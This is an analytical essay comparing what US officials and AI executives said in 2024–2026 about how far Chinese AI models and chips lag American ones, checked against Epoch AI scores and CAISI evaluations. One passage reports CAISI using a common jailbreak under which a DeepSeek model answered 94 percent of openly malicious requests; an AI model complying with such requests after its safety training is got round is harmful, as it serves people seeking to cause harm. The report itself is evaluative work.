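$$\text{lead in the field} = L - (d_{US} - d_{China})$$

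Suppose, for illustration, that American models are nine months ahead of Chinese ones, and that American forces need 24 months to put a new model into service while the PLA needs 12. If an American model is finished in month zero, American troops get it in month 24. China finishes an equally good model in month nine and its troops get it in month 21, three months before American troops get theirs.

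Sullivan's warning is therefore logically sound even if China's laboratories were well behind, but it is harder to judge how likely the danger was. He did not say how long either country's delay was, or claim that the PLA was faster. Neither the Pentagon's December report, which described many plans but few deployed systems, nor Stokes's earlier testimony gave much reason to think it was.

He also had a practical reason to stress speed. His audience would help carry out the memorandum, and he wanted them to change how their agencies buy and use AI, which reassurance about the US lead would not have achieved. His concern may still have been sincere, but the urgency of the speech is weak evidence of how close China was.

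Jeffrey Ding had found it reassuring that China was slow to spread technology through its economy, while Sullivan feared that America's own security agencies would be slow to adopt it. Both could be right, since a country's companies may adopt technology faster than its military does.

Sullivan had asked scientists and company heads what to expect next from AI and found that they disagreed widely. Some thought it would keep improving exponentially and could transform the world within the decade. Others thought progress had levelled off or soon would, in which case most of the value would come from applying existing systems. Sullivan did not choose between these views and said the government had to prepare for the whole range of possibilities.

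How much a short lead matters depends heavily on which group is right, as in the dispute over the Commission's AGI programme. Sullivan's two complaints, about infrastructure and slow agencies, roughly correspond to the two cases. He was most alarmed about the stakes, saying that probably no other technology would be more critical to national security in the years ahead.

He was also less hostile to China than talk of a race suggests. He called a May 2024 meeting in Geneva between American and Chinese officials on AI risk "candid and constructive" and said such talks could correct misperceptions. But he added that they did not lessen American concern about China using AI to repress people, spread misinformation and undermine the security of America and its allies.

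### Two Pentagon judgments from 2025

Defence officials in the next administration still claimed an American lead. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, who directed the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, gave a House subcommittee a written assessment based on information up to 11 May 2025. In *2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment*, Kruse (2025) wrote that advances abroad in AI and other fields would continue to threaten America's "technological advantage". He described China as making a state-led drive to dominate advanced technology and the PLA as "striving" to integrate it, which again describes effort more than results.

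He was more definite about chips, writing that the United States and its allies were ahead in both designing and making them, and that export controls were "slowing" China's efforts. This gives Commerce some support from an agency that doesn't run the controls, though it belongs to the same government. He also wrote that China had used loopholes in the rules and less efficient methods on older equipment "to close the technology gap". The phrase can mean that China had narrowed the gap or only that it was trying to, and he gave no process node or number of years that would show which he meant.

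Kruse did give figures for China's missiles. He estimated that it had about 400 intercontinental ballistic missiles, up from 350 in 2023, and 1,300 medium-range ones, up from 1,000. His concrete example of AI in war came from Ukraine, where AI-enabled drones had been in wide use since 2023. He offered no comparable example from the PLA, which had not fought a war in decades, so outsiders had had little chance to see its systems in use.

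The Pentagon's next China report, released in December 2025, gave the clearest official judgment on how Chinese models did in 2024. The department wrote that Chinese companies and universities had made progress that year on large language models and on reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. This progress had "narrowed the performance gap" with the American models "currently leading the field", according to the passage DefenseScoop quoted.

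That directly compares the two countries' best models, showing which country was ahead and how the gap was changing. Sullivan had said of the same year that America was "continuing to build" its advantage, while the department later wrote that the Chinese had gained ground. Both statements can be true, because Sullivan meant AI as a whole, including chips, talent and safety standards, and a country can improve its own position while a rival improves faster. But his words would have misled anyone who took them to mean that the lead in models was growing.

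Hindsight explains part of the difference. The department wrote after DeepSeek had released R1, when Chinese reasoning models were hard to dismiss. The previous edition of its report stopped in early 2024, so it could not have covered most of the progress in question.

The department also said the PLA could use such models to write code for cyber operations, answer commanders' questions and produce tailored propaganda. It said military-civil fusion gives the PLA "an opportunity" to build recent commercial breakthroughs into its systems. These uses are more serious than the fake content discussed the previous year, although having an opportunity to do this is still some way from fielding a system.

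That same month the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give millions of its staff access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's. Officials announced that models from Elon Musk's xAI would follow in early 2026. Users gave the platform mixed reviews. Fourteen months after Sullivan had warned about slow adoption, the Pentagon was still working on the problem.

The 2025 wording doesn't give the size of the gap before or after it narrowed. The sentence would be true whether China had gone from two years behind to six months behind or from seven months to six.

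## Whether company leaders sounded more alarmed than officials

Some heads of American AI companies were more alarmed than most officials about what would follow if China took the lead in AI, but not clearly more alarmed about the chance of it happening. Those who described the American lead spoke of months, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had spoken of years, but they were mostly talking about models and she was mostly talking about chips. The company leaders also disagreed with each other about as much as with the government.

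### Altman and Zuckerberg in July 2024

On 24 July 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta each touched on China in an interview. Altman said the democratic world had to win and complained about Washington's response. "I don't think we're seeing the level of seriousness that this warrants," he told Axios (2024).

Sam Altman was promoting an article that The Washington Post published the next day. *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) quoted him as writing that the United States "currently has a lead in AI development" but that continued leadership was "far from guaranteed", because authoritarian governments would spend enormous amounts to catch up and overtake it. He did not say how large the lead was. To show that rivals wanted to close it, he cited Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever wins the AI race will rule the world, and China's plan to lead in AI by 2030. Both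 show ambition, and Russia was not a serious competitor in AI models.

Altman was more specific about what he wanted from the government. He asked for help protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model. He also wanted many more data centres and power plants, clearer rules on export controls and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set norms for AI.

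Zuckerberg argued nearly the opposite that day, telling Bloomberg that trying to lock China out of AI was "really wrong", according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg opposes locking China down on AI technology* (2024). He said America could reasonably aim for "a perpetual, like six-month or eight-month lead", but not a lead of five or ten years, and that keeping the shorter lead would be a very big advantage.

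His six to eight months was a target, not an estimate of the gap. It still hints at his estimate, because someone who believed America was three years ahead would be unlikely to propose a lead of only eight months, unless he expected the lead to shrink regardless of what anyone did. Sullivan's stated aim in 2022 had been "as large of a lead as possible", so the two men had different goals, whatever each thought the gap was.

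Meta lets outsiders download the weights of its main models. The day before the interview, Zuckerberg had defended this practice in an open letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because a spy can steal a model that fits on a thumb drive. He also argued that closing them would mostly hurt American universities and small companies.

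### Amodei's strategy and his later estimate

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described what he thought very powerful AI could do for health, poverty, peace and work. He called his predictions "radical" by most standards and thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026.

Amodei proposed an "entente" for dealing with authoritarian rivals, in which a group of democracies would secure its chip supply, build AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay by the physicist Max Tegmark, quotes him describing the aim as "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)". Amodei did not estimate how far ahead the democracies already were.

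He had also discussed competition between the United States and China in August, in the interview *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on AI's Moat, Risk, and SB 1047* (2024). He seems to have supported chip controls there partly because a lead would give developers time to work on safety. The evidence is weak because it comes from Video Highlight's automated summary of the interview, which gives the speaker the wrong name.

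In late January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 was built, was "close to the performance of US models 7-10 months older". He was comparing training dates. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before the essay, and DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December 2024.

But V3 was only close to Sonnet, which Amodei said was still "notably ahead" on many tests. Seven to ten months is therefore a minimum if the lag is measured until the follower matches the leader. R1 suggests a much shorter lag. Amodei wrote that it essentially replicated o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, which OpenAI had released in preview in September, four months before R1. The extra training that turns an ordinary model into a reasoning model was still cheap enough for several companies to do it well,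 but he expected the gap to widen as companies began to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on it.

V3's low cost did not surprise him much either. He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level was falling about fourfold a year, and that a model at V3's lower level would cost about half as much to train as the best American models. A company that trained such a model a year after the Americans would therefore expect to pay about an eighth as much. On this reasoning, DeepSeek was at best on trend, and the new development was that a Chinese company was the first to achieve the expected savings.

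### Smith, Hassabis and Schmidt

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, who handles its dealings with governments, had been saying for some time that China was close to the United States in AI. In April 2023 he told Nikkei Asia that the gap was "almost always measured in months, not years", ThePrint reported. He put three organisations at the very front: OpenAI with Microsoft, Google, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a Chinese research institute. At a Munich Security Conference event that Microsoft co-hosted, he said there was no reason to assume that either country would have "a sustainable leadership position", according to GZERO Media.

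In November 2024, Microsoft president Brad Smith told CNBC that China was in many ways close to the West or catching up. Quartz's *Microsoft's president has a warning about China* presented this as a warning that China was not as far behind as the West might think. But Smith was speaking of technology in general, so the remark is weak evidence of his views on language models. Within two months he sounded more confident. In an online post quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that the United States was "poised to stand at the forefront" of AI, and said Microsoft was on track to spend about $80 billion on it that fiscal year.

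Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, does not seem to have put a public number on the gap in 2024.

Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, belongs in a separate group because by 2024 he was an investor and no longer ran an AI developer. In May he said America was two or three years ahead of China in AI, which he called an eternity in his field. In December he told ABC News that he used to think the lead was a couple of years, but that China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months, and he mentioned DeepSeek. He said this a month before DeepSeek released R1, when most of Washington had not yet heard of the company.

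### The statements side by side

| Who and when | Object | Stated gap | Expected trend | Stakes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies, February 2024 | Recognition systems, chips | None | Trouble making the best chips in volume | Propaganda, surveillance, weapons | None |
| Raimondo, December 2023 to May 2024 | Mostly chips, later models | "A couple of years", probably for chip design | American lead will last | As deadly as any weapon | Chip controls, subsidies |
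| Sullivan, October 2024 | Frontier AI, adoption | None | Lead "not guaranteed" | Probably no technology more critical to security | Faster adoption, more electricity |
| US-China Commission, November 2024 | AGI | None | A race | National security | "Manhattan Project-like" programme |
| Pentagon, December 2024 | Military AI | None | Chip limits "may impede" the PLA | AI at every level of war | None |
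| Altman, July 2024 | AI development | None | Lead "far from guaranteed" | Authoritarian power, cyberweapons | Security, data centres, clearer controls, coalition |
| Zuckerberg, July 2024 | Best AI systems | Six to eight months, as a goal | A short lead can last | "A very big advantage" | Open models |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI | None | Depends on chips | Democracy or autocracy | Alliance of democracies, chip controls |
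| Smith, November 2024 | Technology in general | Close | Catching up | None quoted | None quoted |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Models, chips | Seven to ten months or more | Depends on chips | Lead in "everything" | Stricter chip controls |
| Schmidt, May 2024 (former executive) | AI | Two or three years | None quoted | None quoted | None quoted |
| Schmidt, December 2024 (former executive) | AI | China has caught up | Closed quickly | None quoted | None quoted |

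### The present gap

Raimondo and the company leaders can be compared fairly only on what they said about AI models. In May 2024 she called the American position "dominant". Two months later, Zuckerberg said America could reasonably hope to keep a lead of six to eight months at most. A country can dominate an industry with an eight-month lead, so they may not have disagreed about the facts, but she sounded much more comfortable than one would expect with a lead that short.

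There is little evidence from 2024. Zuckerberg stated a goal, Smith was speaking of technology in general, and Altman gave no number. Amodei gave an estimate, but he had seen DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which did not exist when Raimondo spoke. The company leaders seem to have thought the gap was smaller than officials did, but the evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

People who thought the lead was shorter were also not always more alarmed. Zuckerberg probably thought it was short, but he was the least worried person in the table. Raimondo thought the lead was comfortable but still told an audience that China was the biggest threat America had ever had.

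### Whether the gap would close

Altman said in July that American leadership was "far from guaranteed", and Sullivan said in October that "our lead is not guaranteed". Neither gave a date or a probability, and both statements would be true whether the chance of losing the lead was 10 percent or 90 percent.

The other leaders' views varied widely. Smith thought China was catching up. Zuckerberg thought America could permanently keep a short lead by continuing to make the best systems. Amodei thought everything depended on chips. He cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper processors, and guessed that the big American companies had two or three times as many. He expected export controls to widen that ratio a great deal in the next generation of computing clusters.

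The lag formula used earlier, ln *r* / ln *g*, gives a rough idea of what is at stake in his forecast. If compute grows fourfold a year, again an assumed rate, a twofold shortage of chips gives a lag of six months and a threefold shortage about nine and a half. These lags are surprisingly close to his seven to ten months, but partly by luck, because he was counting all the chips a company owned and DeepSeek trained V3 on a fraction of its chips.

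Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips. If an American company had one million and its Chinese rival still had 50,000, the rival would have one-twentieth as many chips and be about 26 months behind. A Chinese company could buy or smuggle more, but Amodei doubted that smuggling could supply a million, because a country can hide a billion dollars of trade much more easily than a hundred billion.

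So he was more optimistic than Sullivan if Washington enforced the controls and more pessimistic if it did not. He wrote that the controls were working, as Raimondo had said in April 2024, but gave a better reason than she did. Many of DeepSeek's chips were reportedly weaker models that Nvidia could sell legally at the time, and without controls the company would probably have bought only the best. He also wrote that DeepSeek's resources were not much smaller than those of American companies. The controls had therefore changed which chips DeepSeek bought but had not yet held it back much.

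Neither group was clearly more worried about the trend. Raimondo, an official, made the most confident forecast, saying she had "every confidence" that American dominance would last. Zuckerberg, the calmest executive, was almost as confident.

### What losing the lead would mean

Amodei described two possible worlds in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get millions of chips, only America and its allies would have extremely powerful AI, at least for a while. If China could get the chips, both sides would have such AI. He feared the second world even if the two sides were level, because China could put more of its talent and money into military uses and had a large industrial base. China might then take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything".

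Jacob Helberg had also argued, at the US-China Commission's February hearing, that parity with China in AI would amount to defeat for the United States. He based this on China's larger population, while Amodei pointed to its factories and military priorities. Both arguments assume that China would use AI about as well as the United States does, and Jeffrey Ding's work on adoption gives some reason to doubt that.

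Altman's fears were closer to those of the executive branch. He wrote that authoritarian governments would use AI to strengthen their hold on power, force companies to share users' data, spy on their own citizens and build cyberweapons. Raimondo and Sullivan had similar worries about China, and Raimondo's comparison with weapons was at least as dramatic. But Altman wrote that either the democracies or the authoritarians would shape AI and that "there is no third option", while Sullivan had called talks with Chinese officials on AI risk constructive.

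Of the four company leaders whose views are on record, Amodei and Altman were more alarmed about the stakes than most officials, while Smith and Zuckerberg were not. Helberg was about as alarmed as Amodei and Altman.

Tegmark thought people alarmed about America losing to China were worried about the wrong thing. He argued in *The Hopium Wars* that a race to build artificial general intelligence was against America's own security interests, because "the only winners will be machines". In his view, a two-year American lead would not help if nobody could control the resulting system. Amodei also worried about control, but hoped that a lead would leave time to solve the problem.

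### What the leaders knew

Company leaders had information that officials lacked. Amodei had Anthropic's private test results for Sonnet and V3, and he knew when his company trained Sonnet and that the training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. He needed the training dates to arrive at his estimate of seven to ten months. Nobody at the Commerce Department published anything comparable, and a secretary who licenses chip exports had no particular reason to have such information.

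However, comparing one's own models with a rival's also requires knowledge of the rival. Amodei relied on outside reports about DeepSeek's chips and warned that "we can't be certain it is true". He also had to correct his earlier claim in interviews that all 50,000 chips were H100s, the best chip of that generation, because the reports described a mixture. An intelligence agency might have known more about the chips than he did. Officials could also have run the most important test, since DeepSeek had published the weights of its models for anyone to try.

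Inside knowledge is also a poor explanation for company leaders' alarm, because it ought to make the American lead look larger to them than it does to outsiders. American companies usually have models in development that are better than the ones they sell, and their leaders have used these unreleased models.

Company leaders do, however, see how quickly a rival can copy a method. Within a few months of o1's release, several companies were training their own reasoning models. By 2026 Zuckerberg was saying that AI companies copied and absorbed each other's breakthroughs within months, according to Open Magazine's *Zuckerberg Warns China Could Overtake US in AI Race, Urges Faster Buildout*. This might explain why the leaders measured the gap in months, but it doesn't explain why such a small gap frightened Altman and Amodei and not Zuckerberg.

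### How soon they expected powerful AI

The same lead matters more to someone who expects AI to start speeding up AI research. Amodei wrote that AI systems might eventually help make even smarter ones, so that a country could turn a temporary lead into a durable one. Suppose the American leader gets a system that makes research *k* times faster, and the Chinese follower gets an equally good one *L* months later. In the meantime the leader makes

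$$\text{extra progress} = k \times L$$

months of progress at the old speed. With *L* at eight months and no speed-up, that is eight months of progress, which a follower can live with. If research goes five times faster, it is 40 months, and by then the leader might have weapons or cyber tools that the follower can't answer. The follower speeds up too once it has the system, so the gap on the calendar may stay at eight months while the gap in what the two countries can do becomes enormous.

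The multiplier is the weak point of the argument. Faster ideas help less if researchers still wait for chips to run their experiments, and a spy who steals the weights can reduce *L* to almost nothing. Nobody had observed such a speed-up in 2024. Sullivan knew of forecasts of rapid change and prepared for them without assuming they were right, so an official could know the argument and remain fairly calm.

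Still, whether people expected a sudden transformation seems to predict their alarm better than anything else here, including whether they worked for a company or the government. Amodei, the most alarmed of the company leaders, expected extremely powerful AI within two or three years. Smith was much milder. In the post quoted by Fortune, he called AI "the electricity of our age" and wrote about economic success over the next quarter century. Ding also compares AI to electricity, and he finds China's position reassuring. Among the officials, the most alarmed were on the Commission that wanted a crash programme for AGI.

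This evidence comes from a handful of people, and their belief in a short timetable and their alarm about China could have a common cause. Someone who already fears China may find a short timetable easier to believe, because it makes the fear more urgent.

### What the companies wanted

Each leader recommended something that would have helped his own company. OpenAI needs enormous amounts of electricity and computing power, and Altman asked the government to help build data centres and power plants. Meta gives its models away, and Zuckerberg said that open models were how America would win. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and chip controls hinder its Chinese rivals. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* said that Altman's argument was not new but his requests were more detailed than before, and described an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate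 itself.

Smith drew a harsher response from a commentary in The Dispatch, which called his 2023 warning about the Beijing Academy hypocritical because Microsoft itself had helped to create Chinese AI. If that is true, the complaint about Smith is reasonable, but it has no bearing on whether the academy was months behind, and Microsoft's involvement might even make him better informed.

Companies also had a reason to play down the Chinese threat, so the simplest version of this explanation, that they exaggerated it to get favours, is not very convincing. A company benefits from making China look close when it asks Washington for power plants, but from making its own lead look safe when it asks investors for billions. Amodei wrote in the same essay that many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership were greatly overstated and that export controls were more important than ever.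 Raimondo had similarly mixed incentives when she defended her controls and asked for a bigger budget.

Some evidence also counts against self-interest as the explanation. In August 2024 Amodei came to believe that SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on companies like his, did more good than harm after amendments. Someone who used China only to avoid regulation would have opposed it. Schmidt's investments gave him much the same interests in May and in December, so they can't explain why his estimate of the US lead fell from two or three years to almost nothing after he saw new Chinese models.

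Company interests do better at explaining the remedies that leaders proposed, which had barely changed two years later. In July 2026, Amodei called for tighter controls on chips and on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, while Zuckerberg promoted broad access to AI, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Altman was trying to take both sides. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* also described Anthropic as wanting tighter chip controls, and Altman as still talking about democracies against authoritarians.

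Zuckerberg became more alarmed about China between 2024 and 2026, but both of his positions support letting Meta release what it likes. In 2024 he was content with a permanent lead of six to eight months. By 2026 he was warning that any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership, Open Magazine reported. There is reason to treat his view of China with some suspicion, because it changed along with the threat to his business, which came first from people who wanted to lock models away from China and later from people who wanted to slow their release.

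Zuckerberg may still have been right both times, since by 2026 the gap could have become small enough for a month to matter. Fortune (2026) quoted Matt Lane, a lawyer at the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who called Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch on his best day" but agreed with him that open-source AI is important. Lane had no stake in Meta's profits, so his agreement is better evidence for the claim than Zuckerberg's own insistence.

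### Where each side got its ideas

Official estimates supported little of what the company leaders said beyond the claim that America was ahead, which Raimondo had made several times. No official statement before July 2024 forecast that China would overtake America or measured the gap between the two countries' models. Altman cited Putin and China's 2030 plan, and the reports of his article mention no American estimate. Amodei also had no official figure for models to cite, and he cited SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, for his figures on DeepSeek's chips.

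The policy of denying China chips did start with officials and spread to executives. The US government imposed the chip controls in October 2022, two years before Amodei made them part of his "entente" strategy. In January 2025 he argued for stricter controls in a newspaper article with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration. Tegmark noted in *The Hopium Wars* that RAND, which does much of its work for the government, also used the word "entente" for the strategy.

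Concern about electricity probably spread from company leaders to officials. Altman told Axios in July that the country had to build more "data centers and power and water and manufacturing". In September the White House invited him, Amodei, Smith and others to a meeting on AI infrastructure, which Sullivan and Raimondo attended. Sullivan warned about electricity in October. He might have reached that view without the companies, since his staff could add up the electricity that planned data centres would need, but he said he had consulted company heads about the future of AI.

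Several people also had roles in both industry and government. Schmidt had chaired a commission on AI and national security that Congress created in 2018, and Helberg advised the head of Palantir, a company that sells software to the military, while he sat on the US-China Commission. Altman said that the American lead was "far from guaranteed", and Sullivan said three months later that it was "not guaranteed", but given this overlap, they probably didn't form those views independently.

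## How the 2024 estimates compare with measured gaps

Few of the people who spoke about Chinese AI in 2024 gave a number for the gap, and those who did had little data to support it. Researchers have since scored many of that year's American and Chinese models on the same scale, so the estimates for models can now be checked. The estimates for chips can be checked against the dates when each side's factories reached the same process node.

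### Calculating a lag in models

A time lag is the time between the dates on which the first American and the first Chinese model reached the same score. The lag can depend on the test used, since a model can be good at maths and poor at programming. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines each model's results on many tests, known as benchmarks, into a single number called the Epoch Capabilities Index.

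OpenAI released GPT-4, which scores 125.76, on 14 March 2023. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2, which scores 125.54, on 7 May 2024. Epoch AI treats models within one point of each other as equal, so DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 after 420 days, or about 14 months.

Epoch AI made this kind of comparison for each day from 2023 to December 2025, using the best Chinese model available on that day. It left out the first model from each country, which was probably not that country's best. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. American developers made every model that held the top score during those years.

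The lag shrank quickly during 2024, so no single figure describes the whole year. The table pairs three Chinese models with American models that scored about the same.

| Chinese model | Released | Score | American model | Released | Score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7 May 2024 | 125.54 | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.76 | 14 months |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 19 September 2024 | 129.26 | GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.46 | 4 months |
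| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 136.51 | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.44 | 3.5 months |

The last row is the least reliable. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek-V3 the same score as an updated version from March 2025, so the December model's score may be too high. The gap of three and a half months is also slightly below the minimum Epoch AI reports, so "about four months" is a safer figure for the end of the year.

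The other rows are also less exact than they look. The confidence interval for DeepSeek-V2 runs from 118.21 to 128.27. A score at the bottom of that range would not have matched GPT-4, while one at the top would have been at least level with GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released four weeks before DeepSeek-V2.

The measured lag also depends on how models are dated. Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024 and released further versions in May and September, but Epoch AI gives them all one score, 132.33. Dating that score to February gives a lag of seven months for Qwen2.5-72B instead of four.

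A model can also be many months behind but only slightly less capable. GPT-4 Turbo scored only about 1.5 points higher than the original GPT-4, so although DeepSeek-V2 was 14 months behind, it was not far below most of the American models it competed with.

Epoch AI has also published a lag of four months since January 2026, but that figure compares open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. Some American models are open and some Chinese ones are closed, so it doesn't measure China's lag.

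### The same sum for chips

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, began volume production at 7 nanometres in 2018. Huawei began selling a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip five years later, in August 2023. A simpler Chinese 7-nanometre chip, made for cryptocurrency mining, had become publicly known in 2022, which would make the lag four years.

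Raimondo was right in April 2024 that the chip in Huawei's phone was "years behind". A five-year estimate of the gap may be too low, because TSMC was producing comparable chips in volume in 2018, while her under secretary said the Chinese process still had a low yield. By the time Raimondo spoke, TSMC was making 3-nanometre phone chips, two generations newer. Nobody can calculate China's lag at that node until a Chinese factory reaches it.

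Epoch AI found that Chinese AI processors were closing the gap in specifications, but that their software was unstable and badly documented. It expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they could get them, for at least the next few years.

### How the figures did

| Statement | What it described | Measured gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raimondo, December 2023: "a couple of years" | Probably chip design | None for design | Untestable as meant |
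| Raimondo, April 2024: "years" | Chip in Huawei's phone | Five years | Right |
| Schmidt, May 2024: two or three years | AI | 14 months | Too long |
| Zuckerberg, July 2024: six to eight months, as a goal | Best AI systems | Seven months on average, 2023–2025 | Realistic |
| Schmidt, December 2024: China had caught up | AI | About four months | Right direction, too strong if he meant level |
| Amodei, January 2025: seven to ten months | DeepSeek-V3 | About four months | Probably somewhat long |

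Only two of these figures came from an official, and both were Raimondo's. Her "couple of years" is too short for chip manufacturing and too long for models, whichever 2024 model is used. She may have been roughly right if she meant an average of everything that goes into AI, but nobody could test that.

Schmidt's first estimate, made in May when DeepSeek-V2 appeared, was roughly double the measured lag. By December the lag had fallen by about ten months, so his remark that month reflected a real change.

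Zuckerberg's six to eight months was a goal for the US lead, not an estimate of it. When he spoke in July, the best Chinese models with an Epoch score were about level with GPT-4, which was 16 months old, so the US lead was longer than his goal. Two months later, Alibaba's model cut the lead to about four months, or seven using the earlier date for Gemini.

Dario Amodei's estimate is harder to judge because he compared training dates, while Epoch AI uses release dates. Amodei also wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still notably ahead of DeepSeek-V3, but Epoch AI scores the October 2024 version of Sonnet at 134.12, more than two points below V3. This is weak evidence against him because the confidence intervals overlap considerably and V3's score may partly reflect the March update.

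His description of DeepSeek's next model, R1, as essentially a copy of OpenAI's o1 seems to overstate R1's capability. R1 scored 139.33, between o1's preview version at 135.25 and the full o1 at 142.28. DeepSeek first came within a point of the full o1 with its May 2025 update, five months after OpenAI released the full version.

In December 2025, the Pentagon wrote that China had narrowed the gap in language models during 2024. It gave no figure, but Epoch's scores support the claim. At the start of 2024, the best American model with a score was 8.5 points ahead of the best Chinese one, 01.AI's Yi-34B. By the end of the year, the lead had shrunk to about 5.8 points.

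Raimondo's remark in May 2024 that American models were "the most sophisticated" also holds up, since no Chinese model has held the top score.

### Claims too vague to test

Most of the other statements would fit almost any measurement:

- Sullivan and Altman said that the American lead was not guaranteed, which would be true of a lead of any size.
- The intelligence agencies called Chinese companies "world leaders" in voice and image recognition, but an index of general-purpose models can't settle who is best at recognising faces.
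- The Pentagon used the same phrase in December 2024 for Chinese researchers in natural language processing, without saying which systems it had in mind.
- Brad Smith of Microsoft said that China was close or catching up, but he was talking about technology in general.
- The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a race to AGI without saying where either runner was.

Stokes and Luong, who had both asked the government for a proper comparison, gave the Commission no overall figure to test either.

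### The government starts testing

The Commerce Department began publishing measured comparisons of US and Chinese AI models in September 2025. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, produced them under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which called for it to evaluate Chinese frontier models.

In the first evaluation, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every test, and solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safety training, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

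Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the phrase "adversary AI", which is unusual in a laboratory test.

"Far behind" describes some results much better than others. In a later table from CAISI, DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40 percent of the hacking exercises in the Cybench benchmark, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, V3.1 scored 89.0 and the best American model scored 90.2.

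A more serious weakness is that CAISI tested models from only one Chinese company, DeepSeek. Epoch AI scores DeepSeek's V3.1 at 138.53 and a model that Alibaba released two months before the evaluation at 145.26. CAISI's results therefore show DeepSeek's capability and probably understate China's. CAISI did not convert the results into a gap in months.

In December 2025, it added Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to the sample and called the model the most capable from China at the time of its release. Kimi still trailed in software and cyber tasks, but scored 93.1 to GPT-5's 91.8 on a set of competition maths problems.

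### Eight months, or two

On 1 May 2026, the US government's CAISI estimated from measurements that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). Its chart shows roughly the same lag for the best Chinese models over time.

It used a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

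$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Because the method accounts for difficulty, it can compare models that did not take exactly the same tests. CAISI then converted ability to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time. The American model closest in ability to DeepSeek V4 was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

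In DeepSeek's own results, V4 looked about as good as American models that were only two months old. These results from CAISI show that the difference comes largely from the choice of tests.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition maths (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
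| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek V4 was supposed to equal two-month-old models, including Opus 4.6. It matches Opus 4.6 in the first two rows of the table but falls well short in the rest. PortBench is private and the ARC puzzles are nearly private, so developers could hardly have trained on them.

CAISI took sensible precautions by choosing its benchmarks before it saw the results, running the model on its own rented servers, and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a faulty set-up. But outsiders can't check a private test. CAISI also gave each of five subjects equal weight, and giving more weight to science and maths would have produced a shorter lag. DeepSeek V4's score on the only hacking benchmark in the evaluation was an estimate from a subset of the tasks.

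CAISI is part of the department that runs the export controls, so it has some reason to find that China is behind. But it has also reported results that were inconvenient for American companies. Although it found in 2025 that a comparable American model cost 35 percent less to use than DeepSeek's best, it found in 2026 that DeepSeek V4 was the cheaper model on five of seven benchmarks.

### The gap in the summer of 2026

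The next measured lag was shorter. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), this Chinese model, released on 16 June, had about the same overall ability as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025. In cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released a little over four months earlier in February.

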